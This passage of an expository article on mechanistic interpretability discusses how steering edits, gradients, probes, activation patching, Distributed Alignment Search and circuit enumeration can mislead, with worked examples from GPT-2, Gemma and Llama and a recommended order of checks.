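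In the study's main experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside V, partly because each group contained at most eleven comparable prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions. More prompts would help, but 8,551 prompts of 20 tokens would still span at most 8,550 of the 14,592 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream at the last 19 positions.

Scores can mislead even when the edit stays within V. Suppose the output is x³ − 1.5x and the observed values of x are −1, 0 and 1. A regression gives a slope of −0.5, but the average gradient at those three points is +0.5, so a small increase in x raises the output on average.

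Anyone with the weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt. The study compared gradients with linear probes by ablating single features on held-out prompts from tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The probes were regressions of the output on a feature's direction at the last token. The first two columns of figures show how often each method predicted the sign of the effect, among ablations that had an effect. The last column shows how often the probe predicted almost no effect but the gradient predicted a larger one.

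| Model | Gradient | Probe | Probe predicted almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probes scored below 50 per cent partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Many features were never active at the last token, the only position the probes used, so the probes predicted that ablating them would have no effect. But if the probes had performed at chance on the remaining features in the first three models, they would have scored over 30 per cent, so zero predictions probably don't explain the whole shortfall. The Llama figures come from only 23 pairs of features and tasks.

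One example used the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the feature with the highest observational score barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, and the gradient closely predicted both results. (The researchers chose this example after seeing the main results.)

Gradients become less reliable as edits get larger. When the experimenters steered a feature by an amount scaled to its highest observed activation, the gradient nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, the measured effect per unit of steering usually differed from the gradient by more than half its own size. Observational scores are still useful for proposing candidates, but not for predicting what an edit will do.

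### Edits unlike anything the model produces

An actual edit avoids the gradient's approximation error, but it can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single coordinates can move activations outside their natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside. They also found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, produce unnatural activations in language models.

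Some of these departures are harmless, because later layers ignore the directions in which the activation has moved. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a small circuit with four inputs and three units:

$$r_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad r_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

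ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is r₁ + r₂ + r₃, and a positive score means class A. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the class A average minus the class B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
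| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit works in both cases, but in the first only through unit 3, which no natural state activates. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the edit had reproduced the model's usual way of recognising class A.

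An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a context value that can push the decision towards a third class, C. After the edit, the first B state is classified as C once the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas natural states aren't classified as C until it exceeds 1.25. An experiment that used only low context values would not reveal this difference.

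There is some evidence that real models also process injected signals differently from natural ones. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) studied the attention heads that carry an internal signal to the token where a model reports it. Injected signals took a partly different route, with fewer heads helping to carry them and additional heads working against them.

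Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edits move activations from their natural distribution and testing the same edit in different contexts. Another safeguard is to project the edited state back into the region between natural examples. In the circuit above, this moves the first edited B state to the midpoint of the two A states, where the score is 0. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. But the midpoint isn't a natural state either, and both of the states it averages count as A. Experiments that replace an activation with its mean raise a similar concern, because an average of natural states can be unnatural.

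### Parasite features

An intervention can misleadingly give the expected result even if the activation stays close to natural values. This is a particular risk when researchers train a search method to find directions that pass an intervention test. The best-known method, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), starts from a hypothesis about which variable a model computes. It then looks for a direction along which swapping the value between two prompts changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

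*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the search can find a variable that the model doesn't use. Its thought experiment tests the absurd hypothesis that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose a model has a neuron g that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no outgoing connections. A separate direction n controls the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. If n is −0.5 for both nouns, the state (g, n) is (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman".

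We can also swap the value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. Moving it from the "woman" sentence to the "man" sentence adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. Moving it the other way gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Nothing in the model reads g, but the swaps make gender appear to control the verb. This happens because the diagonal combines the first coordinate, which detects gender, with the second, which controls the verb, and only the intervention connects them. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

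They prove that a suitable invertible linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within them. The two directions can even be at right angles. In experiments, a slightly more flexible version of DAS found the gender-to-verb feature in Pythia-1B, and the feature also passed the test on held-out sentences, so testing on new prompts doesn't rule out a parasite.

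A more plausible hypothesis was that Llama-3.1-8B computes a "carry-one" variable when adding two-digit numbers, recording whether the last digits add up to 10 or more. Swapping its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a subspace where such swaps worked. But removing the subspace lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed it for addition. They also found that the same carry information could change answers by amounts other than ten. They acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the removal, which a joint ablation could test.

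Another clue is whether the direction that separates the inputs also controls the output. It did for a real feature that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. In the parasitic cases, the direction that controlled the output was at right angles to the one that separated the inputs.

A graph is less exposed to this problem if researchers choose its nodes before running any interventions, because the search can't then adjust the nodes to pass the intervention test. SAE features may still be somewhat exposed. Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could merge a direction that detects one concept with a direction that controls something unrelated.

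### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even without parasites, an explanation that passes an intervention test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

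They also began with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that matched them under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn more tasks at once, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

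Many of these explanations can coexist because a circuit passes if it works with the rest of the network removed. If two neurons carry the same information, a circuit with either one may pass. By contrast, the effect of an edit has only one correct value once the researcher has specified the component, its new value, the prompts and what to freeze. Having a unique explanation matters for a claim that the model uses one route and not another, though Méloux and colleagues point out that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model.

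Several explanations can also fit the results equally well on a given set of prompts. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. An explanation that attributes the output to the wrong input still correctly predicts the result of every intervention on the intermediate variables, but it fails when the two inputs differ. One commenter suggests adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The author replies that this would correct its predictions but wouldn't make it a good account of how the model works.

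### An order of checks

The cheapest checks can narrow down the candidates for the more expensive ones. A reasonable order is as follows.

1. Choose the variables, the output to measure and the smallest effect that matters. Set some prompts aside for the final test, and vary the relevant concepts independently where possible.

2. Screen the recorded activations for candidate edges, using shuffled data to estimate how many would appear by chance. Also keep a random sample of the rejected edges to test later. If 300 of these show no effect, the share of real edges among the rejected ones is probably below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of 100,000 rejected edges is still 1,000.

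3. Compute gradients for the candidates and for components that the screening may have missed. Look at direct and total effects separately, since cancelling pathways can make a total effect small.

4. Edit one component at a time, including the source of each edge in the random sample. Use values from other prompts in preference to zero, and try several sizes of edit. Check whether the edited activations are unusually far from natural ones and whether they activate normally silent units. Soares and colleagues propose using known experimental results to learn how strongly an observed association limits the size of a causal effect. Their examples rely on clinical trials at similar hospitals, but in a transformer the edits from this step could supply the results.

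5. Where an edit has less effect than expected, freeze or ablate the suspected counterweights and backups together with the original component.

6. To test a particular edge, change only what the second component reads from the first, and leave every other component's input as it was. An effect that remains can't have passed through a third component. It can also help to edit the attention head's queries and keys separately. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, removing directions that encoded the depth of the brackets from the residual stream did little harm, but edits to the queries and keys showed that attention used them.

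7. Repeat the important edits on the prompts set aside at the start, without changing the features or the size of the edits. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) followed this procedure for features that detect a word's first letter, with 416 held-out prompts. For comparison, the experimenters also made edits of the same size along random directions and along features for other letters. An edge whose effect is no larger than those of such controls should come out of the graph.
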